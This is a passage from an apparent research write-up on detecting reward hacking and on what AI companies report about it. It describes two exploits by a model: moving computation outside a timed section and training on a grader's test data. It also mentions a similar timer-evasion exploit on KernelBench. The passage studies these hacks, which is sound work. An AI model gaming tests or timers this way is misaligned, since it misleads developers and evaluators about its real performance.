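The method also needs a suitable comparison. If every model uses an exploit equally often, no group stands out. A hack that appears in only one or two runs may not form a visible cluster. Developers can compare early and late versions of a policy from training, but they would learn of the exploit only after the policy had begun to use it.

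### Reports from AI companies

Companies that train large models see exploits that outsiders don't, but their public reports make it hard to tell which ones their tests had missed. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of findings about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes two hacks as new. In a task to speed up language model training, Mythos Preview moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed section. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it.

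Both hacks appeared in evaluations, so they aren't evidence about what a probe suite missed before training. Whether they count as new depends on the definition. According to the summary, no earlier model had shown these behaviours, but training on the test data is a textbook case. Both hacks would fit easily into RH-Detect's category of evaluation gaming. The timing trick also resembles Opus's exploit on KernelBench, which hid work from the timer too, though a probe for one of these timing exploits might still have missed the other.

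In a 2026 post on cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder to reduce as models advance. It also says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, which implies that earlier checks had not dealt with all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings."
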